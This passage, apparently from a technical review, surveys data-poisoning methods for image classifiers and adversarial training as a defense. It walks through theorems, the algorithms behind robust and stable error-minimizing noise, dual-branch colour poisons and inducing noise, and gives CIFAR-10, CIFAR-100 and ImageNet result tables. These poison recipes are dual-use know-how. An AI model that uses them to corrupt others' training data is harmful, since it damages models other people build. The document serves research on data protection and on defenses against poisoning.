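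The defender also needs less than the full poison budget against reversed features. A training budget of 0.005 leaves each weak feature with a weight of $-0.005$, and accuracy is 35.1%. At 0.01, half the poison budget, those weights are zero and accuracy recovers to 84.1%. Half is enough because training only has to shrink the poisoned mean to zero, and the poisoner used half of its budget to cancel the clean mean.

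### Strengthened and planted features

The poison makes each weak feature agree more strongly with its label, so standard training gives the feature three times the weight it should have. On clean data, the extra weight mostly adds noise. With $\sigma = 1$, this lowers accuracy by at most about 3.5 points. Accuracy is lowest at around 1,111 weak features, where it is 82.7% instead of 85.4%.

Theorem 2 of Tao and colleagues states that both poisons raise the clean error of the best standard classifier, and that reversal always raises it more. Their Theorem 3 states that the best linear robust classifier has a lower clean error than the standard one under both poisons, provided that $\eta$ is below 1/3. Against strengthening, it does so by subtracting 0.02, exactly the amount the poisoner added, from 0.03. The defender then gets better accuracy than adversarial training on clean data would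 have given.

In their 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues let the poisoner strengthen every feature, including the strong one, and proved that adversarial training with a budget equal to the poisoner's returns the ordinary classifier. This classifier is accurate on clean data but relies on the weak features again, so an attacker can fool it at test time.

Strengthening is the model's closest match to error-minimizing noise, but it lowers accuracy by only three points, while real error-minimizing noise lowers it to about 20%. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise adding features that are sparse in clean pictures. The shrinkage rule can handle that case too. Suppose the 30,000 weak features are pure noise in clean data and the poisoner shifts each of them by 0.02 towards the label. Standard training relies on them and gets 60.9% on clean data, and this approaches 50% as the number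 of such features grows. Training with a budget of 0.02 gives them no weight and restores 84.1%. Half that budget gives only 69.0%, because the poisoner doesn't have to cancel a clean mean, so the planted cue is as large as the full poison budget.

### Raising the loss again

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) explains the recovery through the training loss instead. Error-minimizing noise makes the loss small only at the poisoned image itself. The inner maximization in adversarial training searches nearby images for the one with the highest loss, so the model again makes errors it can learn from.

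To check this, Fu and colleagues trained networks on clean and on poisoned CIFAR-10 with several training budgets and recorded the loss during training. Error-minimizing noise lowered the loss much less under adversarial training than under standard training. As the training budget increased, the loss curves for poisoned and clean data grew closer until they matched.

The inequality behind Theorem 1 implies that when the training budget is at least the poison budget, the poisoner cannot make an example look learned if the model would still misclassify the clean original.

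A high loss doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the right thing, though. A network trained normally on error-maximizing poisons has a high loss to reduce, but it does so by learning to associate features with the wrong classes. The feature-based explanation accounts for those poisons better. The loss-based explanation is most useful to poisoners, because it suggests looking for noise that keeps the loss low even after the inner maximization. Fu and colleagues built their robust error-minimizing noise this way.

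### Six poisons at the same budget

Tao and colleagues tested the defense in 2021, before anyone had published a poison designed to withstand it. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against six poisons. One was L2C, a 2019 method by Ji Feng, Qi-Zhi Cai and Zhi-Hua Zhou that trains an auxiliary network to produce the perturbations. Tao and colleagues built the other five. Two perturb each picture separately, using a source model trained on clean data. One of these pushes the picture towards a fixed wrong class, as in the class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues, and the other pushes it towards the correct class, which is a simplified error-minimizing noise. Two more do the same but use one shared perturbation for all pictures of a class. The fifth adds one random pattern per class and needs no source model.

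The poison budget was 8/255, and the defender trained a ResNet-18 with the same budget, taking 7 PGD steps per picture. The table gives percent accuracy on clean test pictures. In the "random noise" column, the defender added random noise of up to 8/255 to the training pictures instead of searching for the worst perturbation.

| Poison | Standard training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
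| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
| L2C | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 |
| Towards a wrong class, per picture | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
| Towards the correct class, per picture | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
| Towards a wrong class, shared | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 |
| Towards the correct class, shared | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 |
| Random pattern, shared | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

Adversarial training reaches 85.18% accuracy on clean data, about nine points less than standard training. On poisoned data its accuracy stays within 2.4 points of 85.18%, so it recovers nearly all the accuracy it could. L2C reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained models slightly more than the other poisons did, but it took over five days to compute, while none of the others took more than 39 minutes.

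Under standard training, the per-picture poison that pushes towards a wrong class did much more harm than the one that pushes towards the correct class, which agrees with Theorem 2. The Gaussian model also predicts that adversarial training does better on strengthened features than on clean data, and here it reached 86.74% against 85.18%. Tao and colleagues saw a similar gain with two variants of adversarial training, GAIRAT (81.90% to 82.68%) and FAT (87.43% to 88.98%). But the shared version of the same poison lowered accuracy under ordinary adversarial training, and all of these are single runs, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence either way.

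FAT, which eases off the search once the model misclassifies a picture, gave the best results overall, with accuracy between 84.22% and 88.98% on the six poisons. Tao and colleagues suggest this may be because FAT uses a tight upper bound on the adversarial risk.

### Why random noise doesn't help

Random noise of the same size could in principle land on the clean original, but it does little because the poison's perturbation is one specific direction among thousands, and a random step almost never points back along it. For a linear classifier with equal weights on the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, an adversary with budget $\epsilon$ can shift the weighted sum by $3{,}072\,\epsilon w$. Uniform random noise typically shifts it by about $32\,\epsilon w$, which is 96 times less, because most of the individual changes cancel. In the Gaussian model, random noise leaves all the means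 unchanged, so the weights stay in the same proportions and the classifier still relies on the poisoned features.

Fowl and colleagues found the same contrast with their class-targeted poison at 8/255. Averaged over five runs, a ResNet-18 reached 83.01% with adversarial training and 6.55% with random noise. Their only clean baseline is 94.56%, under standard training. Judging by the other measurements, most of the remaining gap is the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

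### Other networks and other tasks

Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, computing the poisons on a VGG-16 and training four other architectures on them. Adversarial training raised accuracy substantially in every case. The random shared patterns had no effect on a DenseNet-121 even under standard training, which Tao and colleagues attributed to networks differing in their biases towards simple patterns. They also tested the defense on larger pictures, in a two-class task of telling bulbuls from jellyfish. The budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the usual budget. The defense improved accuracy there too, although the test set had only 100 pictures.

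The defense also works without human labels. In rotation-based self-supervised learning, a network learns to predict the angle by which a picture was rotated, and a simple classifier then uses the network's learned features to recognize objects. The poisons disrupted the rotation task, so the classifier did badly. Adversarial training on the rotation task raised the classifier's accuracy considerably, in some cases to slightly above that of standard training on clean data.

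### Training with less than the poison budget

Theorem 1 offers no guarantee when the training budget is smaller than the poison budget, but in practice a smaller budget is often enough. Fu and colleagues tested this in 2022 on three earlier poisons, all with a budget of 8/255: error-minimizing noise, the class-targeted error-maximizing poison, and the neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA), which computes perturbations using an approximation of how wide neural networks train. They trained a ResNet-18 on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 at five training budgets, where a budget of zero is standard training.

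| Training budget | Clean data | Error-minimizing | Targeted error-maximizing | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 16.27 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 41.53 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 85.13 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 89.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 88.96 |

When the training budget is half the poison budget, accuracy on all three poisons is within 1.5 points of adversarial training on clean data. The error-maximizing poison takes the smallest training budget to defeat, an eighth of the poison budget, and error-minimizing noise takes the largest. The Gaussian model gives the same order, since a planted cue needs a larger training budget than a reversed feature. But the model is too simple to predict the actual numbers. It requires the full poison budget against a planted cue, while the network needed less than half.

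Results on other architectures were similar. At 4/255, Fu and colleagues also trained a VGG-16, a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a wide ResNet on the poisoned CIFAR-10 sets, and none lost more than 2.6 points compared with the same training on clean data.

The poisons were easier to undo on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, error-minimizing noise cut the accuracy of standard training to 1.60%, and adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 raised it to 71.47%, compared with 71.90% on clean data. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, the same budget raised accuracy from 1.26% to 74.88%, compared with 76.20% on clean data. NTGA was the hardest poison to undo on both datasets. At 1/255, it still lowered accuracy by about 6 points on CIFAR-100 and 13 on the ImageNet subset.

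Zhu, Yu and Gao proved that some poisons stay linearly separable when the poison budget is more than four times the training budget. This condition holds in the row for 1/255, where error-minimizing noise and NTGA survive on CIFAR-10 but the error-maximizing poison doesn't. The theorem guarantees only that such poisons exist, so a poison that wasn't designed to stay linearly separable may not do so.

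Tao and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier with the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. When they varied the training budget for a ResNet-18, clean accuracy was highest at about 0.25 for the two poisons that perturb each picture separately, and at about 0.4 for the ones that apply a shared perturbation to a whole class. For the random shared patterns, a budget of about 0.1 was enough to remove most of the damage. The Gaussian model does not explain that last result, since a random pattern is purely a planted cue.

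### Choosing a budget

The best perturbation budget for adversarial training is one where the poison has mostly stopped working and the training itself still lowers accuracy only slightly. A defender who doesn't know which poison they face has to guess, and guessing too low loses far more accuracy than guessing too high. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise, training at 1/255 instead of 3/255 loses about 66 points, while training at 4/255 gains one. With the error-maximizing poison, 4/255 is too high, but accuracy is only about four points lower than at 1/255.

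One cautious rule is to pick the budget with the highest worst-case accuracy across the known poisons. For the three poisons Fu and colleagues tested, the rule gives 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the largest budget in their table, with a worst-case accuracy of 88.02%. On CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset it gives 2/255, with worst-case accuracies of 66.53% and 66.96%.

Theorem 1 is a reason to guess high, but guessing much too high can lower accuracy substantially. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested their linear-model poison at larger training budgets and measured the following accuracies, in percent:

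| Training budget | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31 | 78.15 |
| 4/255 | 86.41 | 83.36 |
| 8/255 | 80.59 | 79.25 |
| 16/255 | 60.15 | 58.23 |

The poison lowers accuracy by ten points when the defender trains at 2/255, but by only one or two at 8/255 and above. However, the defender's accuracy peaks at 4/255 and is 25 points lower at 16/255, nearly all because of adversarial training itself. A defender who trains at 16/255, twice the usual poison budget, to be safe loses more accuracy than this poison would remove at any smaller training budget in the table.

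These choices hold for poisons that don't anticipate the defense, but newer poisons can do better. Zhu and colleagues report that their 2026 poison outperforms earlier ones even under adversarial training.

### Mixtures of clean and poisoned pictures

Adversarial training lets a model learn from poisoned pictures that add almost nothing under standard training. Fu and colleagues poisoned a random 80% of CIFAR-10 and adversarially trained with a perturbation radius of 2/255. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 83.37% accuracy. Adding the poisoned pictures raised this to 91.14% with error-minimizing noise, 91.48% with the targeted error-maximizing poison and 91.74% with NTGA, close to the 92.37% from a fully clean dataset. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 47.99% to between 67.27% and 68.71%.

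Mixing in clean pictures also makes up for a training budget that is too small. With a budget of 2/255, accuracy was only 71.43% when all of CIFAR-10 carried error-minimizing noise, but it rose by almost 20 points when a fifth of the pictures were clean. Scraped datasets will often contain some clean pictures, because not everyone perturbs their photos. A scraper who trains adversarially, even with a small budget, will therefore probably get nearly the full value of data protected by one of these three poisons.

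## Robust unlearnable examples

Fu and colleagues designed robust error-minimizing noise to keep the loss low both at the poisoned picture and everywhere else the defender might search. As far as they knew, it was the first poison that could withstand adversarial training. They call a picture with this noise a robust unlearnable example.

### Three nested problems

Their objective adds a maximization inside the two minimizations that produce ordinary error-minimizing noise:

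$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_s} L\big(f'_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the poisoner's noise and $\eta_i$ is the perturbation a defender would add during adversarial training. The simulated budget $\epsilon_s$ is the poisoner's guess at the defender's training budget $\epsilon_t$.

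For example, if $\epsilon_p = 8/255$, $\epsilon_s = 4/255$ and the noise currently raises a colour value from 120 to 126, the simulated defender can move that value anywhere between 122 and 130. The defender changes all colour values at once, choosing the combination that gives the source model the highest loss. The poisoner then adjusts the noise so that even this worst combination has a low loss.

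### Why the poison budget must be the larger one

Suppose the simulated budget is at least as large as the poison budget. The simulated defender can then cancel any noise by choosing $\eta = -\delta$, as in the proof of Theorem 1, so the poisoner cannot push the loss below that of the clean picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_p}\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon_s} L\big(f'_\theta(x+\delta+\eta),y\big) \;\ge\; L\big(f'_\theta(x),y\big) \qquad \text{if } \epsilon_p \le \epsilon_s.$$

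A poisoner of this kind needs the defender's model to have low adversarial loss on the poisoned data but high loss on clean data. Theorem 1 shows that this is impossible when the defender's search region includes the clean originals.

Fu and colleagues conclude that with $\epsilon_p \le \epsilon_s$ the noise cannot suppress any learnable knowledge. The inequality is slightly weaker than that, as a linear classifier with two classes shows. Its loss depends only on the margin $m = y(w\cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The poisoner can raise the margin by at most $\epsilon_p\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the simulated defender can lower it by $\epsilon_s\|w\|_1$. The margin after both moves is

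$$m + (\epsilon_p - \epsilon_s)\|w\|_1.$$

With equal budgets, the noise and the defender's perturbation cancel, and the adversarial loss on the poisoned picture equals the ordinary loss on the clean one. That is lower than the adversarial loss on the clean picture, where the margin would be $m - \epsilon_s\|w\|_1$, so the noise still makes the defender's task somewhat easier. With budgets of 8/255 for the noise and 4/255 for the defender, half of the noise's effect on the margin remains after the defender's search.

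### The algorithm

The maximum in this objective has no formula that the poisoner could differentiate, so Fu and colleagues run a PGD search for the worst $\eta$, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss at that point with respect to $\delta$.

The other difficulty is data augmentation. People who train image classifiers usually flip and crop the pictures at random, and noise from the plain objective stopped working when they did. Fu and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from work on adversarial examples, expectation over transformation, which means minimizing the average loss over many random transformations $t$:

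$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\; \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_s} L\big(f'_\theta(t(x_i+\delta_i)+\eta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The transformation comes before $\eta$ because a defender first crops and flips the picture and then searches around the result.

On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues use a ResNet-18 as the source model and process 5,000 batches of 128 pictures, about 13 passes through the dataset. For each batch they do the following:

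1. Flip and crop the poisoned pictures at random, then take ten PGD steps to find the $\eta$ that most increases the source model's loss.
2. Hold $\eta$ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise $\delta$. Do this for five random transformations and average the five gradients.
3. Move each colour value of the noise by a fifth of $\epsilon_p$ in the direction that lowers the average loss, and project it back into the poison budget. Return to step 1 until the noise has moved ten times.
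4. Draw one more transformation, search for the worst $\eta$ again, and update the source model to classify the resulting pictures correctly.

Step 4 trains the source model with ordinary adversarial training on poisoned data, as the defender will later train their own model. After the last batch, the poisoner freezes the source model and uses it to compute the final noise for every picture.

Because of the nesting, each batch needs 561 gradient computations with these settings, 550 of them for the noise. Fu and colleagues needed 22.6 hours on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.4 hours for ordinary error-minimizing noise.

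### How well it works

The following table gives the clean accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 that the defender trains on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 8/255. Each of the five columns on the right is a separate poison with its own simulated budget $\epsilon_s$.

| Training budget | Clean data | $\epsilon_s=0$ | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 15.18 | 13.05 | 20.60 | 20.67 | 27.09 |
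| 1/255 | 93.74 | 27.20 | 14.28 | 22.60 | 25.11 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 75.42 | 29.78 | 25.41 | 27.29 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 88.08 | 73.08 | 46.18 | 30.85 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 89.15 | 86.34 | 75.14 | 47.51 | 48.16 |

Against a defender who trains at 4/255, the noise with a simulated budget of 4/255 cuts accuracy from 89.51% to 48.16%, while ordinary error-minimizing noise lowers it by less than one percentage point. With the same settings, accuracy falls from 64.50% to 27.10% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.62% to 41.66% on the first 100 classes of ImageNet.

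Protection depends heavily on the adversarial training budget the poisoner simulates. Noise simulated at 1/255 is excellent up to a training budget of 1/255, weaker at 2/255, and nearly useless at 4/255. Simulating a larger budget weakens the noise under standard training, where noise simulated at 4/255 leaves 27.09% accuracy, compared with 13.05% for noise simulated at 1/255. Fu and colleagues recommend simulating half the poison budget for consistent protection across training budgets, although noise simulated at 3/255 did slightly better in every row of the table.

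This method needs averaging over transformations. Without it, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 89.41% accuracy, practically the same as on clean data. The unaveraged noise still held standard training to 18.55%. The defender used random flips and crops in both cases, so augmentation alone does not remove the false cue. The cue seems to fail only when random crops and worst-case perturbations are combined.

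Blurring the images before adversarial training also helps the defender. In a test with larger budgets, 16/255 for the poison and 8/255 for training, the noise held a ResNet-18 to 36.37% accuracy. Averaging each 3-by-3 block of pixels before training raised accuracy to 68.70%, compared with 74.74% for clean images given the same treatment. With a training budget of 2/255, the blur made little difference, and accuracy stayed below 30%.

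### Stable error-minimizing noise

Fu and colleagues simulate the defender's search both when they update the noise (steps 1 to 3) and when they update the source model (step 4). In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Yixin Liu and colleagues removed this simulation from one place at a time. They used CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255, and measured how long the noise took to compute and how accurate the defender's model became.

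| Perturbation in the noise update | Perturbation in the source-model update | Hours | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Worst-case | 22 | 46.72 |
| Worst-case | None | 15 | 88.28 |
| None | Worst-case | 6 | 37.90 |
| Random | Worst-case | 6 | 30.26 |

The protection vanishes if the source model is not adversarially trained. Fu and colleagues' method also runs a slow inner search for an adversary when it updates the noise, but removing that search makes the poison stronger and cuts generation time to about a quarter.

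The last row is stable error-minimizing noise. In place of the worst $\eta$, the poisoner adds a random perturbation $r$, with each colour value drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon_s$ and $\epsilon_s$, and updates the noise by

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon_p}\Big(\delta - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_{t,r}\,\nabla_\delta L(f'_\theta(t(x+\delta)+r),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

As before, the poisoner estimates the average from a few random draws. Step 4 is unchanged, so the source model still trains against worst-case perturbations.

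Yixin Liu's group suspects that the worst-case perturbations were too uniform, so the noise could overfit to them, whereas random perturbations vary more. To support this, they saved source models and noise at several points during one run of Fu and colleagues' method and measured the robustness of each. They called noise robust if a fresh model could train on it adversarially and still reach a low loss. Robust source models coincided with strong protection, but robust noise coincided with somewhat weaker protection. The result for noise counts against the original rationale that a low adversarial loss protects the data. Since everything in a training run changes together, these correlations are weak evidence about causes, and the ablation is better evidence. It establishes that random perturbations work better, though the overfitting explanation remains a guess.

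The stable noise beat its predecessor at every nonzero training budget up to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset. In the main comparison at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, models reached 31.92% accuracy with the stable noise and 48.16% with its predecessor. The margin was smaller on the ImageNet subset, at 37.82% against 41.66%. A defender can recover some accuracy by stopping training early, using a partly clean validation set, but the highest accuracy Yixin Liu's group reached this way was 57.48%.

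They also tried the noise on a small face-recognition task, with photos of ten people from the FaceScrub dataset. Adversarial training at 4/255 reached 50.56% accuracy with clean photos and 11.11% with protected ones, where guessing gives 10%. Fu and colleagues' noise did almost as well, at 11.48%. Ordinary error-minimizing noise held accuracy to 19.72%, although it fails against adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at the same budgets. The task had only 1,020 training photos and 180 test photos, so the result is at most a hint that small datasets may be easier to protect.

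### Removing the adversary from the noise update altogether

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a similar method in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, but for a different reason. They argue that Fu and colleagues' source model is not robust, because with $\epsilon_s < \epsilon_p$ it receives essentially the same inputs as the source model for ordinary error-minimizing noise. Their argument is hard to reconcile with step 4 of the algorithm, which trains the source model on adversarial examples, or with the ablation above, where this step accounts for all of the protection. Their method makes sense even if the argument is wrong. They compute the noise by plain minimization against the current source model, with no inner adversary, and then train the source model adversarially on the data with that noise added.

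They also add a penalty on the source model's predictions for clean pictures. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the source model gives to class $k$ out of $K$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \Big(p_k(x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2.$$

It is zero when the model gives every class the same probability. The source model therefore learns to classify poisoned pictures but not clean ones, and the poisoner hopes the defender's model will do the same.

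With a training budget of 4/255, this poison lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 23.12%. The algorithm as written doesn't average over transformations, although every experiment used data augmentation. Averaging may therefore be necessary only when the noise update contains an adversary.

### Weak transfer to DenseNet-121

All three groups computed their noise on a ResNet-18 and tested it on other networks. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255.

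| Defender's network | Clean data | Robust error-minimizing | Stable error-minimizing | Fang and colleagues' noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 87.51 | 65.23 | 44.37 | 37.78 |
| ResNet-18 | 89.51 | 48.16 | 31.92 | 23.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.79 | 40.65 | 28.89 | 19.30 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 91.21 | 48.39 | 31.42 | 18.67 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.27 | 81.48 | 77.85 | 72.42 |

The noise transfers well to the other ResNets, less well to the VGG-16, and hardly at all to the DenseNet-121. Fu and colleagues suggest that the DenseNet-121 may be limited in adversarial training, since it also does worse than the others on clean data. That could explain lower accuracy overall, but not why the poison lowers this network's accuracy by under two points and a ResNet-18's by more than 41. The poison probably adds cues suited to the source model's family, and a DenseNet learns different ones.

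A larger poison is more effective. With 16/255 for the poison and 8/255 for training, Fu and colleagues' noise lowered the DenseNet-121's accuracy from 75.75% to 58.70%, still a much smaller drop than the ResNet-18's, from 84.79% to 36.37%. A scraper who suspects poisoning at 8/255 can counter it by changing the network, which loses about six points of accuracy on clean data but recovers 33 on Fu and colleagues' poison.

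### A second perturbation in colour

The methods so far all put a fixed limit on how much the noise can change each colour value. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a perturbation without that limit. The method has a spatial branch and a colour branch, which both push pictures towards a wrong class while the label stays correct.

The spatial branch is close to the class-targeted error-maximizing poison, with the same shift of three places along the list of classes, 30 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The colour branch adds a constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, using the same three constants for every picture in a class, so it might make one class slightly redder and another slightly bluer. Wang and colleagues find the constants with particle swarm optimization, a gradient-free search in which ten candidate sets of constants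 move around and drift towards the best one so far. Both branches average over five saved versions of a ResNet-18 from different stages of its training, so that the perturbations aren't specific to one model.

Wang and colleagues limit the colour shift with three image-similarity scores. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is penalised only below 20 decibels, so a uniform shift of 25 colour steps out of 255 would incur no penalty from it. The other two scores may be stricter, but the combined perturbation is not constrained to 8/255, so Theorem 1 gives no guarantee to a defender who trains at 8/255.

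A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with the dual-branch poison reached 24.96% accuracy, averaged over three runs. With adversarial training, accuracy was 32.43% against stable error-minimizing noise and 59.12% against Fu and colleagues' noise. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it was 15.00% against the dual-branch poison and 31.65% against Fu and colleagues' noise.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 measures each contribution separately. "Ensemble" means that the poisoner averaged over the five saved models, and the figures are the ResNet-18's clean accuracy in percent after adversarial training.

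| Poison | Without ensemble | With ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial branch only | 78.91 | 77.50 |
| Colour branch only | 42.47 | 28.96 |
| Both | 40.70 | 24.41 |

Adversarial training removes most of the damage from the spatial branch, as expected for a class-targeted poison. The poison's resistance to adversarial training comes almost entirely from the colour shift. The spatial branch adds only two to five points, though it matters more against other defenses.

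Wang and colleagues don't report the perturbation budget they used for adversarial training. They followed the official code of Tao and colleagues, whose experiments included an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The results for the older poisons suggest that the defense was weaker than $\ell_\infty$ training at 8/255. Stable error-minimizing noise held accuracy to 32.43% in this test, close to the 29.77% that Zhu and colleagues found with a training budget of 4/255. At 8/255, Zhu and colleagues found that the same noise did no damage. The 24.96% is therefore good evidence that the dual-branch poison beats its rivals under moderate adversarial training, but it doesn't show how well the poison works when the defender trains at 8/255.

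Subtracting each picture's average in each colour channel should remove most of a constant colour shift. Wang and colleagues tried a normalization of this kind together with JPEG compression, and accuracy rose to 67.97%, from 28.88% with compression alone. Models trained on the older poisons reached about 80% with the same combination, so some of the damage remained. The natural next test would combine colour normalization with adversarial training, which already undoes most of the spatial noise. Wang and colleagues instead combined adversarial training with random colour shifts, which recovered only a limited amount of accuracy.

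### Where the protection ends

Apart from the colour branch, every poison here depends on $\epsilon_p$ exceeding $\epsilon_t$. *Stable Unlearnable Example* makes this an explicit assumption, and Fang and colleagues require the same of their simulated budget. In practice, the protection fails while $\epsilon_t$ is still well below $\epsilon_p$.

Zhu and colleagues adversarially trained at larger budgets on CIFAR-10, with the poison budget still at 8/255. At a training budget of 4/255, Fu and colleagues' noise held a ResNet-18 to 39.45% accuracy and the stable noise held it to 29.77%. At 6/255, Fu and colleagues' noise had little effect (81.91%) and the stable noise almost none (86.82%), compared with 87.54% on clean data. At 8/255, neither lowered accuracy. Zhu and colleagues describe both methods as effective only below half the poison budget, but both still work at 4/255, which is exactly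 half.

The linear formula gives a rough idea of why. The noise's remaining effect on the margin is proportional to $\epsilon_p - \epsilon_t$, and this difference shrinks from 4/255 to 2/255 as the defender raises $\epsilon_t$ from 4/255 to 6/255. A false cue works only if it is easier to learn than the real content of the pictures, so a weak enough cue fails even though it is still present. The formula doesn't predict where this change happens in a deep network.

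A poisoner can move the limit by simulating a stronger defender, up to half the poison budget. In Fu and colleagues' table, raising the simulated budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers the accuracy of a defender who trains at 4/255 from 75.14% to 48.16%. Yixin Liu's group also tested mismatched budgets and describes the loss of protection as slight, but noise with a random radius of 1/255 left a defender who trained at 4/255 with 67.52% accuracy, against 31.92% for matched noise. Their figures are also erratic, with 35.63% for a radius of 2/255 and 62.09% for 3/255, so differences of a few points between these methods probably mean little.

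The poisoner can also use a larger budget. At $\epsilon_p = 16/255$, Fu and colleagues' noise still limits a ResNet-18 to 36.37% accuracy when the defender trains at 8/255. In the same setting, even ordinary error-minimizing noise lowers accuracy from 84.79% to 64.71%, though it has no effect when the budget is 8/255 and the defender trains at 4/255. But the larger noise is easier to see, which matters to someone who wants to publish the pictures.

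The scraper also has the advantage of acting last, because it can try several training budgets on pictures that the data owner can no longer change. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 6/255 lowers accuracy on clean data by about two points, but against a poison of 8/255 it recovers 42 points on Fu and colleagues' noise and 57 on the stable noise.

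## Poisons built from robust features

Robust unlearnable examples add a false cue, which a defender can remove by searching widely enough. Two groups instead tried to damage the robust features, which adversarial training keeps, by computing their perturbations on an adversarially trained source model.

### Inducing noise

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) builds on the class-targeted error-maximizing poison, which pushes each picture towards a wrong class $g(y)$ and keeps the correct label $y$. Its version, ADVIN (adversarially inducing noise), has three ingredients, and each was tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The defender trained at the usual 8/255, but the poison budget was 32/255.

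The poisons work partly because their source model is robust. Perturbations from a standard source model barely affected the defender, even at this large budget, while those from an adversarially trained one lowered the defender's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%.

These poisons do more harm when every picture in a class is pushed towards the same wrong class. Wang and colleagues found that giving each picture its own wrong class, chosen at random or as the one the source model rated least or most likely, did little harm. Using the next class in the list as the target, or swapping neighbouring classes, brought robust accuracy down to between 30% and 35%. Adversarial training already copes with perturbations that point in many wrong directions, but a consistent direction can teach the network a false rule that links one class's features to another's label.

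The last ingredient is to retrain the source model on the poisons. A source model trained on clean pictures differs from the defender's model, which starts from random parameters and sees only poisoned ones. The poisoner therefore also starts from random parameters and alternates between two steps:

1. Take 60 PGD steps of 2/255 to move every picture towards its wrong class, as the current source model sees it: $\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} L(f'_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, g(y_i))$.
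2. Adversarially train the source model for 30 steps to give the poisoned pictures their wrong class: $\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\eta_i} L(f'_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),\, g(y_i))$.

The loop stops when the source model assigns 99% of the poisoned pictures to the wrong class, typically before it has seen the whole dataset once. The poisoner then releases the pictures with their original labels. Retraining lowered the defender's robust accuracy from 31.4% to 0.6%.

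The ingredients interact, though. When Wang and colleagues kept the loop but used standard training in step 2, the poison lowered robust accuracy by about 46 points, compared with 51 for the full method, and clean accuracy by about 16 points, compared with 29. So within the loop, a robust source model mainly helps the poison lower clean accuracy.

The full method lowered clean accuracy from 85.14% to 56.52%, and robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack of size 8/255 from 51.71% to 0.57%. The defender gets no warning from the training data, because robust accuracy on the poisoned training images was over 95%, while the same network reached only about 70% on clean ones.

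The poison did nearly the same damage to a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2, and to models trained with TRADES or MART, two common variants of adversarial training. It was weaker against a VGG-11, which kept 67.34% clean accuracy. On photos of ten people from the WebFace collection, the poison cut the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 81.34% to 40.82%.

Some of this damage comes from the large budget alone. Error-minimizing noise at 32/255 cut clean accuracy to 73.42% and robust accuracy to 13.34% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it cut clean accuracy to 58.54%, compared with 63.88% for inducing noise.

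### Four times the training budget

Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee any protection when the poison budget is four times the training budget, so the result doesn't contradict it. Wang and colleagues also trained defenders at other budgets on the same poisoned data. The figures are percentages, and robust accuracy is measured against the 20-step attack.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | Robust accuracy, clean data | Robust accuracy, poisoned data |
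|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62 | 18.05 | 29.26 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 90.17 | 22.16 | 41.05 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 | 56.52 | 51.71 | 0.57 |
| 16/255 | 67.94 | 67.36 | 52.54 | 44.25 |
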